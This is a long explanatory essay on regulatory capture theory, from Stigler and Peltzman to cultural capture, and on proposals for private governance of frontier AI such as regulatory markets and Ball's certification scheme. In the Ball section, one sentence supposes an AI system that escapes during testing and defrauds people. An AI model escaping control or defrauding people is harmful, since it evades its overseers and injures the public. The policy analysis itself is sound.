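An industry also cares about products that compete with its own or that people buy alongside them. Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Building unions have used building codes to resist labour-saving materials.

The last benefit is price-fixing. Even when the state has closed an industry to newcomers, the existing firms may undercut one another. A trucking company could add trucks under a certificate it already held, so limiting the number of companies did not limit the number of trucks. Only a legal minimum price could keep profits above the competitive level.

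An industry does not get these benefits in the form it would choose. Politicians favour small firms more than a private cartel would. When the oil quotas began in 1959, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Hearings and reviews also cause costly delays. Outsiders can influence decisions too, and railroads had to keep running unprofitable lines because the towns along them objected to closing them.

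### Why a small group can outbid the public

In Stigler's account, an industry gets regulation from a political party in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, volunteer fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He also conjectured that many politicians are lawyers because a company can legally send work to a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

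It is harder to explain why the majority, which pays for this regulation, does not vote it down. Suppose a quota costs each of 100 million people $2 a year and gives ten companies $10 million each. The public loses twice what the companies gain. But a citizen who spent an evening learning about the quota would give up time worth more than repeal could save them, and their one vote would be very unlikely to change the result. Each company, by contrast, gains enough to hire a full-time lobbyist.

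Elections make this worse because all voters decide together, infrequently, and choose one representative for hundreds of policies. In a market, a traveller who prefers trains to planes expresses that preference with every ticket, and people who never travel have no say. If a candidate opposed every industry's special favour, all those industries would spend money and effort against the candidate, who could not count on support from voters who had barely noticed each favour. Stigler concluded that the political system responds to the strong preferences of majorities and to many strong preferences of minorities, but ignores the weak preferences of both.

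Larger industries need more political resources to win a law, but the resources needed grow more slowly than the industry, so the smallest industries cannot take part unless they are concentrated in a thinly populated district. Within an industry, each firm would like the others to pay for the lobbying, since it will benefit anyway. This free-rider problem should be milder where a few large firms dominate, though Stigler admitted that he had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave and could offer only plausible conjectures.

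### The tests on truck weights and licences

By the early 1930s all the states limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Stigler asked why some limits were tighter than others, and expected three influences. Farmers who owned trucks would press for generous limits. Railroads would press for tight ones, especially where their average haul was short, because trucks competed much better on short trips than on long ones. The general public would accept heavier trucks where the roads could bear them.

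He tested this with a linear regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others constant. For four-wheel trucks, weight limits were about 2,900 pounds higher for each additional 100 miles in a state's average rail haul, and about 2,600 pounds higher for each additional 10 percentage points of high-quality road. Limits were also higher where more trucks were on farms. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation among the 48 states, but for six-wheel trucks they accounted for only about a quarter. Stigler described all three as statistically significant, but in his table the t-value of road quality for six-wheel trucks is 1.15, below the value of about 2 that researchers usually want before they rule out chance.

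The truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are better evidence than the regressions. Both states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so it is hard to think of a reason for the rule except to protect the railroads.

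However, truckers were the regulated industry here, and the limits hurt them. Most of the pressure came from a competing industry and from farmers. Stigler's theory covers this case because it concerns anyone who can use the state against a rival, but the case does not show a regulated industry steering its own regulator.

His second test concerned occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practise a trade without a licence. For each of 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians, he recorded the year each state first controlled entry. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it made up a larger share of the workforce, because it had more votes, and where more of its members lived in large cities, because they could organise more easily.

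The results were weak. Stigler counted nine statistically significant estimates out of 22, all in the expected direction, but two of the nine have t-values below 2. When he pooled the occupations, living in cities was clearly associated with earlier licensing, but an occupation's size was not. The theory fitted veterinarians best. Most of the occupations served the general public, but veterinarians mainly served livestock farmers, who had a shared reason to resist higher fees. Veterinarians were licensed later in states with a lot of livestock relative to the rural population.

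Stigler also compared licensed professions with unlicensed ones. The licensed ones had higher incomes ($8,741 on average in the 1960 census figures, against $5,768), and businesses employed fewer of their members. This fits his view that employers will fight a licence that raises wages, but it also fits the view that licensing protects the public. A patient cannot judge a physician as well as a newspaper can judge a reporter, so a legislature that cared only about the public would also license physicians and leave reporters alone.

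Stigler claimed only "a modicum of additional support" from this comparison. ProMarket, a publication of the Chicago research centre named after him, later published a blunter assessment, which calls the empirical work crude and notes that the regressions had no robustness checks. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) judged the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in both its logic and its evidence. The 1971 article's influence comes more from its question, who benefits from regulation and who bears its burdens, than from its data.

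### Peltzman's compromise price

Stigler wrote as though one group wins the regulation outright. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman pointed out in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that a politician who wants support has reason to leave every group with something. In Peltzman's model, the regulator chooses a price. A higher price gains support from the industry by raising its profits, but loses support from consumers. The regulator does best at the price where a tiny increase would lose as much support as it gains.

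A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose that at a price p, customers buy 100 − p units, and that each unit costs 20 to make. The industry's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)²/2. Let the regulator's political support be profit plus w times consumer surplus:

S = (p − 20)(100 − p) + w(100 − p)²/2

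The weight w stands for how well consumers can organise, with 0 meaning that the regulator can ignore them and 1 meaning that a dollar to them counts as much as a dollar to the industry. Raising the price slightly changes support at the rate 120 − 2p − w(100 − p). Setting this to zero gives the regulator's chosen price:

p = (120 − 100w)/(2 − w)

| Weight on consumers (w) | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Profit plus consumer surplus |
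|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 2,844 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

At w = 0 the price is 60, which is what a monopolist would choose. At w = 1 it falls to cost. Any weight above zero pulls the price below 60, because profit hardly changes near its peak. Cutting the price from 60 to 59 lowers the industry's profit by only 1 and gives consumers 40.5. A regulator therefore does better by not giving the industry everything, even if consumers have very little political power. But the price stays above cost as long as the industry's profits carry more weight than consumers' savings.

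Who gains from regulation depends on what would have happened without it. When w = 0.5, the regulator lowers the price from 60 to 46.7 in an industry that would otherwise be a monopoly, and consumers gain. The same regulator raises the price to 46.7 in an industry where competition would otherwise have held it at 20, and consumers lose. A regulated price well above cost therefore does not show whether consumers gained or lost. Peltzman expected regulation mainly at these two extremes, because no one gains much from regulating an industry whose price is already close to the political compromise.

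An obvious weakness of the model is that nobody observes w, so one can always choose a weight after the fact that makes the regulator's decision look like the best political bargain. Testing the model requires an independent sign that consumers had become stronger or weaker before the price moved.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's later view that the theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but has trouble explaining "social regulation", the rules on health, safety and the environment that were multiplying when Stigler wrote. A clean-air rule applies to firms in many industries, most of which would rather not have it. They may still try to influence the rule, but it is hard to argue that they acquired it.

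### Regulators who depend on a firm's information

In the Stigler and Peltzman models, everyone more or less knows what a regulation does. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole started from the fact that a firm usually knows its own costs better than anyone else. A legislature therefore employs an agency to learn those costs. The agency sometimes succeeds, and the firm may then want it to withhold what it learned.

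Suppose a firm claims that a project costs 100 when it could do the work for 80. If the legislature believes the claim and agrees to pay a fixed 100, the firm keeps 20. The firm would give up almost all of that 20 to stop the agency from reporting the true cost, whether through a bribe, a friendly campaign or the promise of a job. The legislature can respond by rewarding officials who report the true cost and by reducing what the firm gains from hiding it. Under a contract that repays the firm's actual costs and lets it keep a quarter of any savings below 100, the firm gains only 5 if the agency stays silent.

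That protection weakens the incentive to cut costs, because a firm that keeps only a quarter of any saving has much less reason to cut them than one that keeps it all. Laffont and Tirole (1991) conclude in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that the threat of industry influence pushes a legislature towards contracts that let firms keep less of their savings, which economists call low-powered. Some apparently wasteful regulation may therefore be a defence against capture rather than a sign of it.

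In Laffont and Tirole's model, an interest group also has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature ignorant, because a friendly agency can help it by not reporting what it knows. The agency can help a group that wants the facts disclosed only if it has found them. In the working-paper version, *The politics of government decision-making*, they explicitly reject the view that regulation goes to whichever group will pay the most.

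A regulator can depend on a firm's information without any deal between them. In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of their book on capture, Moss and Carpenter discuss work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on very complex industries. A regulator who honestly pursues the public interest may still have to rely on what the firms say, and the regulator's decisions will tend to suit them. McCarty argues that this can be the best available outcome if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. The firms' advantage in such a case is real, but it is not evidence that they corrupted the regulator.

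### Cultural capture

Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to see the world as its members do. The law professor James Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, and his main example is American financial regulation before the crisis of 2007–2009. He argues that regulators do not form their beliefs by argument and evidence alone. They are more likely to accept a view from people they regard as part of their own group, people of high social or intellectual standing, and people they know. An official who admires bankers and spends time with them may therefore find their arguments convincing even without expecting a job at a bank.

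Kwak begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 because its credit card late fees broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, that meant only South Dakota, where Citibank had located its card business, could limit them. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but in 1996 the Supreme Court deferred to the OCC's reading and ruled for the bank. In 2003 the OCC proposed to exempt national banks from more state laws and received over 2,700 comments. Most of the individually written letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept its central provisions.

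These decisions pleased the banks, but it is hard to prove that the banks' culture produced them. Kwak concedes that reasonable people could defend most of the policies at the time, for instance because a single national rule on fees might make credit cheaper. The crisis does not prove that the policies were mistakes at the time, since reasonable decisions can turn out badly. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) again granted that he could not isolate the cause, because regulatory decisions have several sufficient explanations and nobody collects data on whose children go to school together.

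Cultural capture is probably common, to some degree, wherever officials and firms share a profession. But the idea is easy to abuse, because critics can always attribute officials' disagreement to the people they associate with, and the officials can't refute the charge. The explanation is more convincing when it is based on something observable, such as officials hearing the same argument from two sources and believing only the one with higher status.

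### How airlines and truckers lost their protection

Within a decade of Stigler's article, Congress removed the protection in his two main examples, airlines and trucking. Governments would rarely do this if industries acquired regulation and were strong enough to keep it. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened most of interstate trucking to new firms.

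Most of the large airlines opposed deregulation at first, though United, the biggest, came to support it. The truckers' association and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, opposed it to the end. These groups were concentrated and had large stakes, while the main beneficiaries of deregulation were millions of travellers and shoppers who had hardly organised. Regulators also began deregulating before Congress acted. The economist Alfred Kahn, who became chairman of the CAB in 1977, used the existing statute to let airlines cut fares and enter new routes. Within months, the CAB started to dismantle the protection it had given the industry for forty years.

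Defenders of Stigler have a partial answer. The CAB fixed fares but not the number of flights, so airlines competed by flying more often with emptier planes, and the extra cost used up much of the profit from high fares. By the 1970s, airlines had less to lose from deregulation. In Peltzman's terms, regulation generates less political support as the profits it provides shrink. This explanation fits trucking less well, because companies were still paying large sums for one another's operating certificates in the late 1970s, which they would not have done unless the certificates still earned a profit.

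The two cases therefore support Stigler's description of what the regulations did better than his explanation of why they lasted. New firms entered as soon as the law allowed, which confirms that the old rules had kept them out. But ideas also mattered. Economists had spent years producing evidence that regulated fares were too high, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that publicized it when voters were angry about inflation. Stigler's account leaves some room for this, since he expected the diffuse majority to become a little more effective as information became easier to get, but he did not suggest that the majority could defeat the trucking industry.

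### A standard of proof for capture

In a later note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this reasoning, a rule that benefits large firms was intended to benefit them.

The economist Roger Noll warned that almost any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so a researcher who looks for winners and an organisation that represents them will nearly always find both.

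Carpenter's article "Protection without Capture" (2004) gives the objection a mathematical form. He modelled an agency, much like the Food and Drug Administration, deciding when to approve a new product. The longer it waits, the more it learns about the product's safety, but the more impatient patients become. The first drug for an untreated disease attracts strong demand, so the agency approves it relatively quickly. When a fifth drug arrives, patients have alternatives, and the agency can wait for better evidence. Established companies can also benefit because the agency knows more about them. The result looks like a regulator shielding existing firms from new competitors, but no firm in the model has influenced anyone, so an advantage for incumbents cannot by itself prove capture.

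Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three kinds of evidence before anyone makes the charge. Put as a checklist, a claim of capture should:

1. State what the public interest required in the case, in a form that facts or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that the policy moved away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

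Claims of capture usually fail on the last item. A motive is not enough, nor is a suspicious coincidence, such as a regulator later taking a job with a company. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because companies do not always leave records of their intentions, but they think seeing capture everywhere is currently a much more common mistake.

Radio regulation shows why the list is useful. In 1927 the new Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Later writers called this capture, a classic favour to existing stations, based on little more than the fact that those stations gained from the shortage. Moss and Carpenter report that Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence that the broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest, including listeners and the makers of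 radio sets, had supported the decision, because more frequencies would have made sets more expensive and might have worsened reception.

Airline regulation probably comes closest to passing the test. There was wide agreement that it did not serve the public, and witnesses told Congress in 1975 that the CAB was behaving like a cartel, but Carpenter and Moss consider proof of the airlines' own role elusive. The Texas truck rule does well on the first two items because its text is so hard to justify. However, Stigler inferred the railroads' participation from the shape of the rule and offered no record of what they did.

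Capture identified by the checklist can be strong or weak. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, while weak capture reduces the regulation's net benefit but doesn't eliminate it. Moss and Carpenter express this as B − K − C, where B is the benefits of the regulation, K its ordinary costs and C the further loss due to capture. If the regulation only has to do more good than harm, capture is weak when the result is above zero and strong when it is below. With benefits of 100 and costs of 60, a loss of 25 from capture still leaves a net gain of 15, so repeal would hurt the public. A loss of 50 from capture would result in a net harm of 10.

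The right remedy depends on whether capture is strong or weak. Stigler's followers often found capture and immediately called for deregulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst. That is plausible, but the claim comes from a book of mostly American case studies whose editors set out to show that capture is preventable. No one has measured C across a representative set of agencies.

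An industry can also use its influence to weaken rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make regulation less strict or less costly for themselves than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They think it has become more common than the entry barriers that worried Stigler. Abolishing an agency ruined by corrosive capture would give the firms what they wanted, so it may be better to replace it.

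### Why clear rules do not cure Stigler's problem

Lowi and Stigler described some of the same agencies and agreed that organised producers often benefit more from them than the public does. Lowi traced the problem to legislatures leaving questions open, whereas Stigler thought a legislature may itself decide a question quite precisely in an industry's favour, in return for its support.

Stigler's evidence weakens the case for better drafting as a solution. As Carpenter and Moss observe, the truck weight limits and licensing laws came mostly from legislatures, with relatively little involvement from agencies. Texas set a limit of 7,000 pounds, which was as exact as today's federal truck limits, and it kept trucks from competing with trains. A law that forbids cutting hair without a licence is equally clear. Both laws would pass the test of juridical democracy, Lowi's remedy.

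A clear statute may even make an entry barrier more secure. Kahn could open up the airline industry before Congress acted because the CAB's statute required it to grant routes according to "public convenience and necessity", a phrase loose enough to allow almost any policy. If Congress had barred new airlines from the main routes, he would have had to enforce the ban. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told the Senate in 1975 that "the fault lies with the discretion the agency has and the use of it". This is close to Lowi's diagnosis and fits the CAB's first forty years, but in its last few years travellers benefited from the same discretion.

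Lowi's remedy helps with part of Stigler's problem, because a published rule is easy to find and easier access to information gives the losers a better chance. But most of them still have too little at stake to act on it. Stigler thought it pointless to lecture regulators about the public interest, and compared economists who attacked the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads to people who criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for serving the carriers.

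The two arguments therefore call for separate checks on any proposed law. Suppose a legislature required every company that trains a large AI model to hold a licence costing $50 million a year. The requirement would be general, exact and easy to enforce, so Lowi would have little objection to its form. But the fee might stop new competitors from getting started, while a large developer could pay it easily. The law's value would depend on how much danger it prevented. To judge whether it was an instance of capture, we would need to know who had asked for the fee and why.

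## The case for giving discretion to agencies and private regulators

Lowi wanted Congress to take decisions back from the agencies, and the courts to enforce this. Defenders of delegation seldom deny that agencies bargain with the firms they regulate, but they argue that Congress and the courts have faults too, and might make worse decisions or none at all. Some writers on AI policy would go further and hand much of the regulating to licensed private organisations.

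### Why Congress writes vague laws

In *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy*, James Q. Wilson objected to Lowi that vague laws follow from the way American government works. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a bill much as ministers drafted it. An American bill must get through two separately elected chambers and past a president who may belong to the other party, and no leader can order the members to agree. Sponsors have to build a majority group by group, and each detail they add gives somebody a reason to withdraw support.

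Suppose 60 of 100 legislators want less pollution from factories. Thirty-five will vote only for a limit of 10 units, because they think a looser one would legitimise dirty plants. The other 25 will accept only a limit of 20 or more, so neither 10 nor 20 can pass. A law that calls for reductions "to the extent feasible" gets all 60 votes, and an agency picks the number later. A ban on vague laws would not make the 60 agree, so the likely result is no law, or a number chosen to win the last few votes.

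Wilson compared Lowi with Albert Dicey, the British legal scholar who opposed the new administrative law of his day partly because it would allow the welfare state to grow. Someone with Dicey's views could welcome a rule that blocked new programmes. Lowi gave no sign of opposing the welfare state, so for him losing those programmes would be a drawback.

A follower of Lowi could answer that Congress does write clear laws when enough people are watching. The Clean Air Act of 1970, which passed almost unanimously, required car makers to cut two major pollutants by 90 per cent within about five years. Lowi suggested that environmental statutes were clearer than most because the politics behind them was so intense and public. However, the car makers did not meet the deadline, and Congress had to postpone it in 1974 and again in 1977. Wilson's side can argue that this happened because Congress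 set a number before anyone knew how to reach it. Lowi's side can say that elected members at least made the concession by a recorded vote. I think both are right, so the choice depends on how much harm a delay would do.

### Accountability through presidential elections

The law professor Mashaw (1985), in *Prodelegation*, argued that administrators should make political decisions, and that broad delegation can make government more accountable. Voters often choose a member of Congress for what that member does for the district, but they choose a president with national policy more in mind. A presidential election can change policy much more when statutes leave agencies some room, because the new president can appoint new officials and change course within a year or two without first winning over Congress. Mashaw also pointed out that constituents who dislike a vague law can punish the legislators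 who voted for it.

The FTC broadened its policy on unfair competition in 2022, after a new president took office in 2021 and appointed a new chair, which is roughly what Mashaw had in mind. *Loper Bright* has since left less room for such changes, because judges now decide what an ambiguous statute means, and their reading should not depend on who won the last election. Congress can still openly give an agency a choice, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate".

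Lowi's followers can reasonably reply that a presidential election covers hundreds of policies at once, so it is weak evidence of what voters want from any one agency, and that the president's staff can supervise only a few of the agency's decisions. Lowi's own book *The Personal President*, published the same year as Mashaw's article, describes an office with so much power, and such high public expectations, that no president can meet them. Schoenbrod (2020), a long-standing critic of delegation, holds that the original constitutional norm required Congress itself to make the rules of private conduct, and that electing a president does not satisfy it.

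Critics may also exaggerate how much power delegation gives an agency. According to Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016), Congress can legislate on any subject within its constitutional powers without giving reasons or evidence, while an agency's authority is far more limited. Those limits apply to binding rules, which courts can review. But a vaguer statute gives a judge less to compare the rule with, and courts may never review an agency's informal understandings.

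### Courts and legislatures have lobbyists too

By the 1980s many legal scholars had concluded from the work of Stigler and his successors that if organised groups distort what legislatures and agencies do, judges should defer less to those bodies. Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, accepted the theory for the sake of argument but denied that this conclusion follows.

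Interest groups also influence litigation. Firms that can afford lobbyists can also afford test cases and expert witnesses, and they would have more reason to spend money in court if judges took more control of policy. Trade associations were among those who sued to overturn the FTC's rules on non-compete clauses and car dealers, although the courts may well have been right about the law.

Elhauge also doubted that making laws harder to change would discourage lobbying. Suppose a favourable law is worth $10 million a year to an industry. If the industry expects the law to last five years, it will spend up to $50 million to get it, ignoring interest. If new obstacles to repeal extend the law's expected life to twenty years, it is worth $200 million. The obstacles also stop laws that would help the general public, because supporters of those laws are less able to pay for a long campaign.

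Elhauge argues against stricter judicial review and expressly leaves aside whether power should move between legislatures and agencies. He cites William Page for the view that interest groups influence agencies more easily than legislatures, and Mashaw and John Wiley for the opposite view. His argument therefore applies to Lowi's remedy only by extension. It undermines the assumption that moving a decision out of an agency reduces interest-group influence, but it doesn't show that the agency was the best place for the decision.

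Lowi's judges would only send an empty statute back to Congress, without choosing the policy themselves. Elhauge also argues that nobody can call a group's influence excessive without first assuming what the outcome should have been. That is a serious problem for Stigler but not for Lowi, who objected to the bargaining even when the result was good. Lowi is more vulnerable to the practical objection that judges would have to decide how clear a statute must be. Schoenbrod calls the present test "mush" because it depends on a question of degree, which judges cannot compare across very different subjects. Requiring "clear standards" would leave them with much the same question.

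### Giving public-interest groups a seat

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, wanted to keep official discretion but change who oversees it. They valued discretion because inspectors and firms often do better by cooperating. For example, if an inspector overlooks a trivial breach and the firm fixes the serious hazard, both avoid legal costs.

A hypothetical example shows when this cooperation lasts. At each visit, a firm gains 3 if it complies in good faith with a flexible inspector. If it cheats, it gains 5 at that visit but only 1 at each later one, because the inspector then enforces the rules strictly. Let q be the chance, after any visit, that the same firm and inspector will meet again. The firm's expected total is 3/(1 − q) if it always cooperates and 5 + q/(1 − q) if it cheats, so it does better by cooperating when q is above one half. At q = 0.8, the totals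 are 15 for cooperating and 9 for cheating.

Now suppose the agency rotates its inspectors to prevent cosy relationships, and each new inspector doesn't know the firm's record. If q falls to 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the firm cheats. *Tripartism* (2018), the online version of a 1991 article in which Ayres and Braithwaite first set out their remedy, states that in general, long acquaintance encourages cooperation but also capture and corruption. Rotating staff, limiting their discretion and making one agency cover several industries all make both capture and cooperation harder.

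Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, tripartism, brings in a public-interest group such as an environmental organisation or, for workplace safety, a trade union. The group receives the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and may sue or prosecute under the same statute if the regulator will not. A firm that wants a corrupt deal must then win over the group as well as the official. The group could itself grow too friendly with the firm, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place. They also considered some of what people call capture desirable, as when an inspector ignores a paperwork offence and gets a safer factory in return.

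Lowi would have seen tripartism as the same bargaining with a third party added. The government has to choose the group, which invites his complaint about the antipoverty programmes of the 1960s, that official recognition privileges a group's leaders. Contestability helps only where a rival group exists and has the money to compete. Even so, tripartism improves on a private meeting between an agency and a firm, because the group has a reason to object and a right to go to court. It does little about the missing legal standard, because the three parties can still bargain over what a vague phrase means.

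### How regulatory markets would work

Tripartism assumes that the regulator has information worth sharing. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that governments can get such information about AI by ordinary means. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which trains frontier models and would presumably be a customer of the system the paper proposes. They first published this proposal in 2019.

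Hadfield and Clark see two defects in current policy. Legislatures cannot turn aims such as fairness into technical requirements fast enough, so governments pass the job to private standards bodies. Those bodies then settle questions of value without answering to voters. This lack of accountability mattered little in 1836, when the private Franklin Institute worked out how to stop steam boilers exploding, because everyone agreed that explosions should be prevented. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring program. Hadfield and Clark also had to pay about $2,500 to read fourteen international AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

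Their alternative has five steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, for-profit or non-profit, that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company in the field must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and may switch.
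4. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It may build its own technology, for instance software that searches driving data for signs of risk.
5. The government audits the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

All the regulators must achieve the outcomes the government sets, so in theory they compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract engineers and investors who would not work on regulation in a government department.

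A regulator could also hold licences in several countries. In one example, seven regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of people. One country might license all seven while another rejects the one that uses panels. A company would pick a regulator whose licences cover the markets it wants, and no country would have to adopt another's rules.

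The proposal comes closer to Lowi's ideal than most delegation does if the outcomes are numerical. A maximum accident rate is about as clear as a weight limit for trucks, but a goal like "public confidence in road safety" would leave as much discretion as the broadest statutes Congress wrote in the 1930s. The proposal also has the bureaucracy set the outcomes, so a legislature could delegate the goal to an agency, which would then delegate the method to a company. A follower of Lowi would want the legislature to vote on the maximum accident rate.

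### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

Regulatory markets require companies to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making participation voluntary and rewarding it, and California's SB 813 proposed a similar scheme. Dean Ball acknowledges a large debt to Hadfield and Clark. He was a fellow of several policy organisations, including Fathom, when he wrote the paper.

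Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. Each body publishes standards for safety and security, certifies frontier developers that opt in and meet them, and audits those developers once a year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's models can no longer sue the developer for compensation under tort law. The developer loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also remains liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a system escapes during testing and defrauds people.

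Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose service the fraudster used, because suppliers of a technology with so many uses would then be liable for nearly everything their customers do. He also doesn't trust juries to set technical standards. His comparison is weaker than he suggests because, by his own account, many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his plan would leave the detailed rules to private bodies that developers choose.

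Ball's account of capture follows the cultural and informational versions of the theory, in which nobody has to be corrupt. He worries less about capture by AI companies than by other interest groups. He thinks technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. He also thinks a single powerful AI regulator would attract lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. They might demand, for example, that a licensed professional review whatever an AI system produces in their field. Ball says such conflicts are political and belong in legislatures, a position close to Lowi's. He would therefore deny the commission broad power to make rules.

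Ball concedes that the private bodies would need staff from the AI industry, some of whom would hold shares in the companies they judge. He suggests making staff sell such shares, barring recent industry employees from the boards and capping their proportion of the staff.

An opinion piece in City Journal proposes a digital regulator that would not even aim to be independent. The industry would organise and design it, and Congress would then grant it enforcement powers. The model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, which works under a federal supervisor. The piece recommends self-regulation to technology executives as close to "a get-out-of-jail-free card". Ball's separation between the developer and the certifier is a substantial safeguard by comparison. The industry-designed regulator resembles the recovery codes of 1933, which trade associations drafted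 and the government made binding.

A follower of Lowi would object that Ball's arrangement gives a role to the commission, the certifier and the developer, but not to people harmed by the misuse of certified models. A person who lost her savings to a criminal using such a model could not sue the developer for carelessness. She would have had no say in giving up that right, though she might accept the exchange if certification prevented enough crimes.

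### Rare disasters and a handful of customers

Both proposals need some way of telling a good private regulator from a bad one. This is much harder for catastrophes than for car accidents, which happen often enough for the government to compare regulators' records. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a bad regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the good regulator has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the bad one has an 82 per cent chance. The government would usually see two clean records and be unable to tell which regulator was better.

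Hadfield and Clark in effect concede this in their example about biological weapons. Licensed companies would try to make frontier models help with such weapons and report whether they succeeded. At first there would be no metric, so an expert group would decide whether a testing company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model is safe in this respect, and what "high confidence" means. This is expert discretion under a vague standard, though it may be the best anyone can do at present. The experts would probably come from the same small field as the people they license.

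Ball asks for even less measurement at the start. His commission would review whether an applicant is technically able to certify developers, and legislators could set targets later, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents, once they had data. But his plan would also reduce the supply of data, because it is meant to avoid litigation, and he notes that damages are difficult to estimate without it. If lawmakers adopt the plan, they should require public incident reports from the beginning.

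The other shared assumption is that regulators compete for clients, but frontier AI has few companies to compete for. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support a healthy market of regulators. Even if there were six developers of equal size and three regulators with two clients each, a regulator that annoyed one client would risk half its income, while the client would only have to switch regulators. The market works better for something like hiring software, where a regulator might have hundreds of clients and would lose little income if one left.

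Hadfield and Clark themselves warn of the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis. The sellers of those investments paid for the ratings. According to Hadfield and Clark, the agencies were also shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees, and inspectors had repeatedly reported that its oversight was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark reply that a government can watch ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies, but they accept that their model cannot work if the government lacks the will, money or engineers to do so.

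Ball's defence against lax private regulators is a collective penalty. If the commission revokes a regulator's licence, every developer it certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid regulators with a reputation for leniency, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely revocation is. If a lenient regulator saves a company $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $500 million, the company should avoid that regulator only if choosing it adds more than 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of revocation. Ball calls the penalty blunt and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct, which makes revocation unlikely. Revocation would be least likely for a regulator that had certified most of the leading developers, because it would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

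## What the evidence shows about industry influence on AI policy

Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of regulatory capture. Some think the companies use their influence to keep rules weak, voluntary or unenforced, which is corrosive capture. Others think the leading laboratories want demanding rules as an entry barrier of the kind Stigler described, because smaller competitors and the makers of open models (which anyone can download and run) would struggle to comply.

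Both accusations could be true, because AI companies want different things. A company that gives its models away gains from an exemption for open models, while a company that sells access to closed ones may not. One company can also support strict rules on safety testing and oppose them on copyright. The evidence therefore has to connect particular companies with a particular rule and show whether they wanted it stricter or looser, not just show that "the industry" has a lot of influence.

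### The accusation that companies keep rules weak

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies can use safety and privacy tools both to avoid the law and to change it. They take this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote code to reduce the burden copyright law placed on them.

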